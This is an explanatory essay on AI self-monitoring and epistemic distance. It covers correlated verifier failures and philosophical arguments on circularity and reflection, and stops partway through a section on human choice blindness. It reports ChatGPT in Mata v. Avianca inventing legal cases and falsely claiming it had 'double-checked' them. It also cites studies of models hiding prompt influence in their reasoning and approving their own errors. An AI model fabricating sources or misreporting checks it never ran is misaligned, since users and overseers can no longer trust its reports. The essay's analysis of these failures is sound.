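# Can a language model stand back from its own thinking? Self-monitoring and epistemic distance

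## What self-monitoring is, and what distance from one's own thinking would require

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users often ask it to check what it has just written, and developers build such checks into their products. A model that judges its own answer is self-monitoring. In 2023, a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, made one such check public.

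Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who researched the reply, had limited access to federal cases and turned to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. It generated six judicial decisions that do not exist. Schwartz asked it whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for the source, the reply included an apology for earlier confusion and an assurance that, "upon double-checking", the case does exist and is available on the commercial case-law databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT gave the same assurance about the other invented cases. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reprints the exchange from the court exhibit.

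ChatGPT had not double-checked anything. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, points out that this version could not reach either database and produced the kind of sentence that tends to follow a question about sources. Nagel, a philosopher, uses the episode to open an argument about the value of reflection in people. Other people exposed the invention. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them, the court ran its own search, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. The citation given for *Varghese* belonged to a different case. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

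Schwartz first suggested that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him, but later said he had already suspected the truth when he asked. Castel held this change in his account against him. It is therefore unclear from the record whether the reply deceived anybody. The record does show that when a model was asked about something it had invented, its reply included a report of a check and a wrong verdict.

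### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are numbers it computes as it processes a text, so they change from token to token. Everything the model uses to answer a question comes from its weights or its context, which is the text it is processing. The context can include standing instructions, the user's messages, documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output.

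When a model checks its own thinking, it matters that its earlier output is in the context. Nagel describes how a chatbot's assertion joins the context and helps determine the most probable continuation, so that a backstory for a fictitious case becomes more likely than a retraction. In a chat, the context also contains role labels, which mark whether a passage comes from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the standing instructions of whoever runs the service). The network receives these labels as tokens like any others, so an experimenter can present a sentence the model wrote under the user's label without changing a word of it.

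Developers produce the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens across an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between outputs and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. According to Nagel, this did relatively little to prevent fabrication in the ChatGPT of 2023, because the raters liked answers that sounded substantive and often could not tell whether they were true.

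A conversation doesn't change a model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of natural language as feedback for models, sorts feedback mainly by whether its effect persists. Criticism during use redirects a single episode, and training or a stored memory is needed to carry the lesson further. If ChatGPT had retracted *Varghese* when Schwartz asked, the next lawyer with the same question would still have been using the same model.

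### Four kinds of self-monitoring

Researchers in this area use terms loosely. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, find the psychological term "metacognition" applied to prompting techniques, retrieval planning, confidence calibration, tool control, correction by a verifier and several other things. They argue that it should refer to a system's capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt its own activity, and they exclude conscious introspection from the definition. Self-monitoring is narrower and does not require consciousness either. The same model runs two processes: a generator, which produces an answer, reasoning or action, and a monitor, which judges it. Self-monitoring practices differ mainly in what information the monitor receives and what it outputs.

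A model can correct itself while it is still writing. For example, it might write "wait, that should be 14" halfway through a calculation and continue from the new figure. The generator and monitor then share one stream of tokens, and the monitor's context includes the error and everything that led to it.

Once the answer is complete, a person or a program starts a second pass by handing it back to the model with an instruction to check it, either in the same conversation, as Schwartz did, or in a fresh context without the earlier discussion. Much depends on whether the model also receives an external signal, which is information about correctness that does not come from the model, such as a test result, a database search or a known correct answer. Researchers call revision without any such signal intrinsic self-correction. Tayal and colleagues name circularity as the main difficulty with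 self-critique, which degrades when the critic has the generator's blind spots and cannot identify what is missing when the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

A confidence report attaches a number or a phrase ("90% sure") to an answer. A model's token probabilities don't directly give its confidence in a claim because, as Nagel explains, they concern the wording. If a model could put the same fact in ten equally good ways, it splits the probability among them, so each sentence gets a low probability even though the model would get the fact right every time. A statement of confidence in the claim is therefore additional output, and researchers disagree over whether it depends on anything in the model besides the answer itself.

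Finally, a model can report on its internal states, such as which method it used, what it took into account, or whether some idea was active while it wrote. These reports can be fluent but false. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which the prompt contained a suggested answer, and models often followed the suggestion without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Even a true report doesn't prove that a model has introspective access to its states. A model may describe adding numbers by carrying the one because textbooks describe addition that way. Introspective access also requires that the state itself cause the report, without the model inferring the state from the visible text.

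Ji and colleagues would add to all of these the condition that tracking some feature of one's activity counts as metacognition only if something can act on the result. On their account, many studies stop at the measurement. The condition is reasonable for system design, but it can wait, because whether a warning is worth acting on depends first on how the warning relates to the error.

### Distance as independence of failures

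"Epistemic distance" has no settled technical meaning in research on language models. A second look is useful because it might catch what the first got wrong, so a working definition is the degree to which a monitor's failures are independent of the failures it is meant to catch. Every monitor misses some errors, but a monitor has little distance if it tends to judge badly in the same cases where the generator goes wrong, and for the same reason.

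Suppose a model misdates a treaty because most of its training text carried the wrong date. The same model then acts as monitor and approves the date, because the same text shaped its judgement. This is a shared error, in which the monitor misses the mistake for the same reason the generator made it. If the monitor had approved the date because it misread the question, the miss would have been accidental, and another check would have a fair chance of catching the mistake.

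Han and colleagues argue that shared error is built into self-reflection. A model critiques its output using the same weights that produced it, so, they argue, the critique has the same errors and blind spots. In people, the processes that monitor a response are at least partly distinct from those that generate it. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Shared weights are a good reason to expect shared errors, but they don't guarantee them, because the same weights compute different activations from a different context, and judging an answer is a different task from producing one. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors are shared.

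Distance in this sense is easy to confuse with other things one might want from a monitor, starting with separateness. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models that take both images and text, using questions about medical images. For answers already known to be wrong, the same model solved the problem again in a fresh context, with its first answer hidden. Although this second attempt was a separate process by any ordinary standard, its answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Tayal and colleagues' survey describes the same limit in debate between several copies of a model, where participants with common biases arrive at redundant agreement. Conversely, a single model might gain some distance by changing the operation. Jin and colleagues mention the familiar example of an equation, where finding a solution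 may take several steps but checking one takes only substitution. A slip in the derivation need not recur in the substitution.

Accuracy can mislead even more. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, then monitors itself by solving each one again. If it repeats the same five mistakes, it approves all 100 answers, so its verdicts are 95% accurate even though it has caught no errors. A much weaker monitor that made different mistakes would catch some of the five. A stronger model's answers aren't necessarily easier to monitor, either. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 monitors with 15 generators and measured separately how often right answers were accepted and wrong answers rejected. As the generators improved, acceptance of their right answers approached 100%, but their wrong answers became harder to reject. Weak generators more often make surface errors, such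 as contradicting themselves, which a monitor can spot without knowing the answer. Some errors of strong models may be hard for any monitor to catch. This is a different problem from the monitor and the model making the same errors, but a single accuracy figure does not separate the two.

Detachment means treating one's own output as one would treat someone else's. Language models often lack it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models correct when presented as another's work but leave uncorrected in their own. More detachment can help a model correct these errors because it already has the ability to do so. It doesn't help with the treaty, because even a perfectly impartial model would still have the wrong date in its weights.

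Introspective access does not guarantee distance either. A model might report truthfully that it recalled the date directly, with no competing candidate, and the date would still be wrong. Access would help if some internal state differed between right and wrong answers and the report reflected that difference, but this needs its own evidence. A monitor can also have plenty of distance without access, like the clerk who looked up *Varghese* and knew nothing about ChatGPT's activations.

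In a more ambitious sense, standing back means questioning the standards by which one judges. Independence of failures does not measure this, because something counts as a failure only relative to a standard fixed beforehand, and any measured distance is relative to that standard too. A suite of software tests can be highly independent of a programmer's slips, but it cannot show whether the tests cover the right behaviour or whether anyone should build the program. If generator and monitor both treat a well-formatted citation as a good one, and the experimenter scores them by the same rule, the data will contain no failures.

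### How to measure it

A monitor that flags every answer catches every error but is useless, so the basic measure compares how often a monitor flags wrong answers with how often it flags right ones. A flag is informative if the monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, but not if it flags 80% of both. Some monitors give each answer a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers then often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

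Accuracy alone hides this because it depends on how common errors are. *The Future of Facts* (2026) states that when one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a monitor that approves everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful monitor has to beat 90%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) follows the better practice of reporting both how often models flag flawed chains of reasoning and how often they flag clean ones.

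Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of failure by testing six models as monitors on five sets of medical questions. The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts overall were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones, so their mistakes tended towards approval.

These figures show poor monitoring but not yet a lack of distance, because a monitor that is lenient towards every model would produce much the same numbers. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written which. Their statistical model allowed for some monitors being more lenient and some generators making more plausible errors. After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors. The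 odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the monitor had produced it. At the lower ratio, a monitor that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own, and at the higher ratio about 90%.

This result comes closest so far to measuring distance as defined, because it compares how often a model misses its own errors with how often it misses other models' errors, after adjusting for how hard those errors are. The effect sizes probably do not carry over to other settings, since the models were small and the same team found in a side analysis that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

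The comparison depends on having real errors from the model being tested. Researchers call errors the model made itself on-policy, and errors written by people or other models, or inserted by an experimenter, off-policy. Off-policy errors are convenient because experimenters can make as many as they like and know where they are. But a monitor may be excellent at catching them and still miss most of its own generator's errors, in which case a test that uses off-policy errors overstates the monitor's distance from its generator.

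### What repeated checks reveal

An easy remedy for a mediocre monitor is to run it several times and keep only the answers that pass every time. Whether this works depends almost entirely on distance, and an invented example shows how much distance matters. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of errors and, for simplicity, never flags a right answer.

If each check misses 40% of errors, independently of the others, two checks together miss 16% and three miss 6.4%. Now suppose that the monitor cannot detect 30% of the errors at all, and that each check misses one in seven of the rest. A single check still misses 40%, because one seventh of the remaining 70% is 10%. But repeating the check helps only with the errors the monitor can detect, so after three checks it has still missed the full 30% and about 0.2% more.

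| Number of checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 30% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30.0% |

Suppose 300 of a thousand answers are wrong. The two monitors would be indistinguishable after one check, but after three checks, 19 wrong answers would remain in the independent case and 91 in the other.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Jiangang Han, 2026) develops the general theory, in which each wrong answer has its own probability of getting past the monitor. The errors that survive several checks tend to be the ones with a high probability of passing, so each later check catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. If some share of errors always passes, there is a limit to how much repeated checks can raise the odds that a surviving answer is right. In the invented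 example that share is 0.3, so no number of checks can raise those odds by more than a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The theory also measures how far misses repeat, using the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. This is Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)), where α is the probability that a given wrong answer passes one check and ᾱ is the average of α over all wrong answers. The correlation is 0 when the checks are independent and 1 when the monitor catches each error on the first check or never. For the monitor with the invisible 30%, it is 0.64. Even a modest correlation makes repeated checks much less effective than independent ones. In Han's illustration, half of all answers start out wrong, a check passes 30% of errors on average, and the correlation is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the surviving answers are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent.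 After ten checks, the gap is about three-thousandfold. Han is a single independent researcher and tested the theory on synthetic data, so these numbers follow from assumptions, not from observing any model. The correlation is easy to estimate, however, because it takes only two verdicts on each wrong answer.

Real monitors also flag some right answers, so each extra check discards good answers along with bad ones. Han shows that if right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass, the surviving answers become more reliable over the first few checks and then less reliable.

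Repeated misses don't prove that a monitor and a generator share an error. A monitor from a different company, trained on different text, may be unable to read handwriting, and it will miss the same handwriting errors every time for a reason unrelated to why the generator made them. The repetition shows only that the misses have a common cause. Only a comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors, like the one Jin and colleagues ran, gives evidence about whether that cause also produced the errors. The result is equally bad for whoever relies on the answers, but the remedies differ. Improving the monitor's ability to read handwriting will fix the first problem, while a shared error requires either a monitor with different training or outside information.

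Distance therefore comes in degrees. The correlation can take any value between 0 and 1, and for actual monitors it tends to fall somewhere in the middle. Han cites a finding that a panel of nine judge models from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four monitors, each with its own blind region, and rejected any answer that at least one of them objected to. The effective rate of blind spots fell from 0.76 to 0.40. Complete independence of the blind regions predicts about 0.24, and occasional misses outside those regions account for the difference. As the paper states, the simulation assumes the blind spots and does not demonstrate their size in real models. It does illustrate that monitors with different blind regions can catch errors that the same monitor, run four times, would keep missing.

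A monitor's distance also varies with the kind of error. Substitution may give a model a fairly independent check on its algebra, but it can't help with the date of a treaty. Using a human monitor instead doesn't completely remove this variation. *Critical or Compliant?* found in its experiments that omissions were the hardest flaw for both people and models to detect in a chain of reasoning, harder than contradictions or invented facts, which at least appear in the text. A human reviewer probably helps less with omissions than with other errors.

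## The circularity argument: can a faulty thinker vouch for itself?

An experimenter can measure how often a monitor shares its generator's errors, but according to an old argument, the measurement is unnecessary when the two are the same thinker. If the thinking is faulty, its examination of itself is faulty too, so its approval is no evidence that it is sound. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the question is useless because he would say yes whether or not he was honest.

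Applied to language models, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In self-monitoring, the monitor has the same weights as the generator.
2. Whatever distorted those weights distorts both the answer and the check.
3. A check supports an answer only if it could have gone against the answer despite that distortion.
4. Therefore a self-check gives an answer no support.

Han and colleagues come close to this when they argue that shared weights give self-critique a "structural confirmation bias." They say this bias lets an early error spread through later steps, because the critic accepts the same premises, and that further rounds of reflection may make the model more confident in a wrong answer. They conclude that thinking, in people and machines, is reliable only while connected to signals from outside the thinker.

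Their predictions are more moderate. They expect revision with an external signal to improve accuracy more than self-critique does, given the same model and number of rounds. Without such a signal, they expect the gain to depend on how well the model's critique separates right answers from wrong ones, which they suggest measuring by AUROC. But a monitor that shared all of its generator's blind spots would approve everything, so there would be nothing to measure. They treat shared error as varying from task to task, which leaves room for some self-checks to give support.

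### The fuel gauge

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But the only way to check a belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window is to look, which relies on sense perception again. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument that reads it.

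The argument from the 97% doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, so it isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He suspected that memory, introspection and reasoning have the same problem, since any otherwise good argument for the reliability of one of these faculties seems to need premises that come from that faculty.

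Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the standard example of this problem, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never had any reason to think it reliable. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Since she can also see what the gauge reads, she infers that the reading was correct. She does this every day without ever looking in the tank, builds up a perfect record for the gauge, and concludes that it is reliable.

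Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps uses a process that is in fact reliable, so the theory implies that she now has justification for trusting the gauge. Most philosophers find this absurd, and they call her procedure bootstrapping. Titelbaum points out that the procedure doesn't need a long record. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could use this procedure to conclude from a single reading that it was always right.

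Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, because such theories make it too easy to know that the source is reliable. But if we must know that a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge, we have to learn this from a source that we already know is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has a fully satisfactory way out. Philosophers also disagree about how much to restrict this type of reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that some modest restrictions are enough and that a blanket ban is unwarranted.

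Roxanne's procedure is easy to reproduce with a language model. A developer could have a model mark its own answers to a thousand questions, then report the share it marked correct as its accuracy. If the model repeated all its mistakes when marking, it would mark every answer correct, including the wrong ones.

### Investigations that cannot come out badly

Titelbaum's explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping doesn't depend on settling the dispute over reliabilism. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't give her justification for denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. He argues that no correct theory of justification should allow such an investigation, except in some special cases such as memory loss.

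He illustrates this with a king who has heard, from an unreliable source, that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard equally convincing stories if it had been false.

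ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real resembles the jester's stories. The model would probably have written much the same about a real case, so the assurance was no evidence that *Varghese* existed.

Philosophers usually say that Roxanne should have made an independent check, such as lowering a dipstick into the tank. Titelbaum observes that they say very little about what "independent" means. He tentatively suggests that it partly means the investigator can notice when the check fails to support the claim.

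In work on disagreement, David Christensen defends the principle that people judging how far to trust themselves on a disputed question should set aside the reasoning that led to their answer. In his best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other's answer by saying that the right answer is $43 and so the other must have made a mistake. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), connects this to bootstrapping. If people could count every disagreement as the other person's mistake, they could build up a record of superior judgement just by disagreeing.

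By this standard, a monitor that follows the generator's reasoning step by step to the same conclusion has not checked it independently. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly, since the models that Jin and colleagues tested mostly gave answers that agreed with their original errors even when those errors were hidden. An experimenter can remove text from the context but not the influence of the weights, without which the model couldn't judge anything. The principle is therefore workable only if it applies to a specific doubt and requires the monitor not to rely on whatever that doubt is about.

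Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, put an independence requirement into a formal definition. They define a capability as the true pattern of acceptable responses to a set of questions. An evaluator questions either the model or this true source, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects it. The model does well against the evaluator if the evaluator accepts both about equally often, which they write as

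|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| ≤ ε

where e is the evaluator, g the model, μ the true source and ε a small tolerance. Both the model and the evaluator are products of learning from examples of the capability, and the definition requires that their examples be independent samples. An evaluator that somebody has built directly from the finished model breaks this rule. In the simplest case, it asks a yes-or-no question and accepts the reply if the model would have given the same one. If the model always answers a given question the same way, this evaluator accepts the model every time and rejects the true source wherever the model is wrong.

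Murty and colleagues conclude that such self-evaluation can't support a claim about the model's abilities, although it may be useful for other purposes, such as helping human evaluators. Their condition is weaker than it sounds, because it would allow developers to use the same learning method twice, provided that each run had its own sample. Using separate samples removes errors caused by the accidents of one sample, but errors that the method makes on any sample will recur. The definition also assumes that the examples are correct. If most text gives the wrong date for a treaty, a model and an evaluator that learn from separate halves of it will both learn the wrong date.

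### One misprint in a shared table

The premise that the monitor and generator have the same weights is true by definition. The next premise, that whatever distorted the weights distorts both the answer and the check, does not follow from it. Suppose a multiplication table has a single misprint, which gives 7 × 8 as 54. Looking up 7 × 8 again gives 54 again, but somebody who looks up 7 × 4, finds 28 and doubles it gets 56, and so discovers the misprint using the same table.

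The wrong date for a treaty might be a similarly local fault in a model's weights. Asking the model who signed the treaty and when they held office may produce facts that rule the date out. The model may lack those facts or fail to connect them, but it could catch the error without any change to its weights.

Other distortions are broader. Nagel describes raters' liking for substantive-sounding answers. If this gives a model a general preference for such text, the preference may affect both what it writes and what it approves, whatever the topic. Asking a different question won't avoid the problem, just as a different calculation doesn't help if every entry in the table is wrong in a consistent way. How far a given distortion reaches therefore has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from shared weights.

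The remaining premise is about what it takes for a check to support an answer. It is plausible, and it condemns the jester and the fuel gauge. But many self-checks meet it. The models that Jin and colleagues tested objected to 29% of wrong answers, and a check that sometimes rejects an answer can come out badly. Random rejections would do that too, so the support depends on how much more often the check passes right answers than wrong ones:

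odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

Suppose a model gets 700 of a thousand answers right, then checks its own answers, passing 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 560 right answers and 120 wrong ones pass. An answer had a 70% chance of being right before the check. It has an 82% chance if it passes and a 44% chance if it fails. The result is therefore ordinary evidence about whether an answer is right, even though the model is checking itself.

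The calculation also shows where the circularity argument is right. Suppose that 90 of the 300 wrong answers are shared errors, which always pass the check, and that only 30 of the other 210 pass. The check then raises the proportion of shared errors among the wrong answers from 30% to 75%. A pass is good evidence against an accidental slip but no evidence against a shared error. The circularity argument is therefore correct for questions on which a shared error is the only likely kind, such as the date of the treaty.

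Some experiments also count against the argument's sweeping conclusion. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, accept that a model criticising its own answers has the same knowledge and potential biases as when it wrote them. Yet they found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, became more accurate by criticising and correcting its own answers. It was the only model they tested that improved this way, and some of the others got worse.

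### The reply that nobody has an outside standpoint

Even where a model's self-examination is circular, one might reply that people are in the same position. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, without ever putting it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on others while they do it.

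Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, develops this reply in two essays. In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007), he describes the human brain as a flawed lens that, unlike a mouse's brain, can learn about its flaws and correct for them. In one optical illusion, for example, two lines look unequal, but a ruler shows that they are the same length. We read the ruler with the same eyes that misjudged the lines, and this works because the illusion doesn't affect reading a ruler.

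In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what could justify trusting induction, or our own brains. He answers that we have to examine them as well as we can with the brains we have, because we have nothing else to use. He distinguishes this from simply assuming that our brains are trustworthy, since an honest examination might change our minds. But he also imagines minds that reason in reverse, and expect whatever has happened often to be less likely to happen again. These minds pass their own examination, because they take their method's past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time. Self-examination can find a flaw that conflicts with something else the thinker believes or does, but a thinker whose errors are consistent with each other has no such conflict to find.

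Alston's defence of circular arguments has a similar limit. He argued that a person can be justified in believing what she sees without first having justification for the claim that sight is reliable. If so, she can be justified in each premise of the argument from the 97%, and the argument can justify its conclusion. It still can't persuade anyone who already doubts perception, because they would doubt the premises. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston conceded that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. If crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting such arguments has even worse consequences than Alston thought.

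Alston added that people have no alternative to the ways of forming beliefs that they are already committed to. The encyclopedia objects that this only makes it practical to rely on them, which a sceptic never denied. Language models raise a further difficulty because their users usually do have an alternative. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, suggests that people may be entitled to trust their own faculties without prior evidence that they are reliable, but not external sources such as a gauge or another person. On this view, a language model might reasonably begin by relying on its own reasoning, if it is a thinker in the relevant sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone else should rely on it. ChatGPT was an external source for Schwartz, who could have looked for *Varghese* in a law library.

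### Monitoring the monitor

Adding a second monitor to check a possibly faulty one doesn't solve the problem if both are the same model. If the first monitor has approved a wrong date for a treaty, the second has to judge the date itself to tell whether the approval was correct, and it has the same wrong date to judge by. A third monitor would be in the same position. Titelbaum illustrates the point in a note with a dashboard light that indicates whether all the dashboard lights are working. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, sets a related limit on how far a formal system can certify its own proofs.

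Alston uses the regress for a different purpose. Suppose somebody insists that a condition, such as seeing a tree, can't justify a belief unless one also has justification for thinking that beliefs formed this way are generally true. Seeing the tree and having that justification together form a richer condition. By the same reasoning, this condition isn't enough either without justification for trusting it, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and Alston asks why seeing the tree shouldn't be. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith turns a similar regress against the idea that reflection is what makes beliefs trustworthy.

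This means that a self-monitoring verdict can count as evidence even if no higher monitor has verified it. If a check is more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones, a pass supports the answer, whether or not anyone has tested the check. But nobody can establish that the check is reliable in this way by having more copies of the same model review it.

A higher-level monitor can help if it gets different information or answers a question that the fault doesn't affect. A second monitor with a record of the tools ChatGPT had used could have shown Schwartz that ChatGPT had not looked up *Varghese*, despite claiming to have double-checked it. This would have required no knowledge of case law, but the monitor still could not have determined whether the case was real.

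### Trusting an answer and trusting the model

Barnett separates bootstrapping from a more direct circularity he calls self-verification. Roxanne, who bootstraps, never asks the gauge about itself, and her procedure gives a favourable result whatever the gauge reads. Self-verification means asking a source whether it is reliable, and the answer can be no. The philosopher Keith DeRose had used this fact against Reid. Using a faculty can reveal that it is unreliable, so it is some evidence of reliability when this doesn't happen.

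Barnett calculates how much a thinker's word about itself counts as evidence in a simple case. Carol meets a stranger who is equally likely to be a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers yes or no at random. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes. All knights would say this but only half of fools would, so the chance that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If he had instead said that another person, also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, was a knight, the chance that this was true would have risen to 3/4. His word about himself is still evidence, but it is weaker because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs by claiming to be a knight.

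The stranger's answer stops being useful if he might also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly. Suppose all three types are equally likely. A knave also says yes when asked whether he is a knight, so after a yes, the chances are 40% for a knight, 20% for a fool and 40% for a knave. Carol can be more confident that he isn't answering at random, but not that he will answer the next question correctly, because his expected accuracy is still 50%, as it was before she asked.

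A model that often guesses will sometimes contradict its own answers when it checks them, so consistent agreement is evidence that it isn't guessing. But a model that has learned something false may agree with itself as reliably as one that has learned the truth. The encyclopedia describes the same difference in eyesight. A person whose vision was unreliable at random would notice, because her beliefs would be full of contradictions, but she might never find out if it were unreliable in a systematic way.

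Disagreement between a model's outputs is more informative than agreement. If a model gives an answer and then says that the answer is wrong, at least one of the two outputs is mistaken, and we can know this without outside information. Self-checks can therefore show that a model is unreliable. Passing them is evidence against random unreliability, but it doesn't establish that the model is reliable, because a consistent error would also pass.

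A model's self-checks can still be evidence about a particular answer, as in the calculation where a pass raised the chance of being right from 70% to 82%. Calculating that increase requires knowing how often right and wrong answers pass, which takes a set of questions with answers that don't come from the model. A developer who has measured these rates can rely on the check for new questions of the same kind. The rates may be quite different for another kind of question, where the model's errors have other causes.

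## Whether stepping back improves belief: the dispute over reflection

Philosophers usually call self-checking in people "reflection", the ability to examine one's own beliefs and ask whether to keep them. Many think it guards against error, while others think it mostly makes people surer of what they already believed. Psychologists have tested parts of this dispute on people, and Nagel has extended it to chatbots.

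Christine Korsgaard gives a well-known description of stepping back in *The Sources of Normativity*. She argues that other animals attend only to the world and simply believe what they perceive, while people can also attend to the perception itself. For example, a driver who sees what looks like water on the road may have an impulse to believe that it is water. Once she attends to this impulse, she has "a certain distance" from it and can ask whether the way the road looks is really a reason to believe it is wet.

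Korsgaard, whose main subject is moral obligation, thinks that once the driver steps back, the impulse no longer settles the matter and the driver needs a reason. For her, to call something a reason is to say that it has survived reflection. She doesn't think stepping back gives people a clear view of their own minds, and she holds that our knowledge of our mental states is no more certain than our other knowledge.

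Stepping back in this way doesn't make a person's check independent of her errors. Someone who has often read the wrong date for a treaty can step back, notice that the date feels familiar, and keep believing it for that reason.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa contrasts instinctive "animal knowledge" with reflective knowledge, which he calls "more admirable". Nagel reports that Sosa regards reflection as a way to make our beliefs more reliable. Some philosophers go further and say that knowledge requires passing some test of reflection.

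### Kornblith's case against reflection

Hilary Kornblith replies to Sosa that there is "no second-order magic". A belief about one of my beliefs is another mental state with its own causes, and like any other, it sometimes responds to good reasons and sometimes doesn't. If prejudice can distort my opinion of a colleague, it can also distort my opinion of whether I am being fair to her.

Kornblith also makes the empirical claim that reflection usually ratifies what people already believed, leaving them more confident but no more accurate. He says that when we ask ourselves why we believe something, we often confabulate. We infer reasons that would make sense of the belief, and they seem to us like reasons we had all along. His claim varies in strength. Nagel quotes him calling reflection "a mixed bag" in one passage and "almost useless" for improving reliability in another.

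Reflection can change a person's confidence without changing their accuracy, as an invented example shows. A woman answers a hundred questions, gets 70 right and is 70% confident on average. She then thinks of reasons for each answer without changing any answers, and finishes 85% confident on average. She still has 70 right answers, so she is now overconfident. Reflection could have helped her, even with the same answers, if it had lowered her confidence in the 30 wrong ones.

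Some philosophers defend reflection on grounds other than reliability. *Reflection On* (2016) answers Kornblith with an account of reflection's role in justification. Such an account might be correct even if all his empirical claims were true, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants reflection to catch errors.

### What people miss in themselves

A Swedish experiment seems to show people confabulating. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

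Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and their later comments raised the figure to no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so some of the explanations were truthful.

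But people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version with 32 participants in Singapore, who pointed out 16.9% of swaps at the time. By the end, after being asked whether there had been any problems, 75% of them had mentioned a swap.

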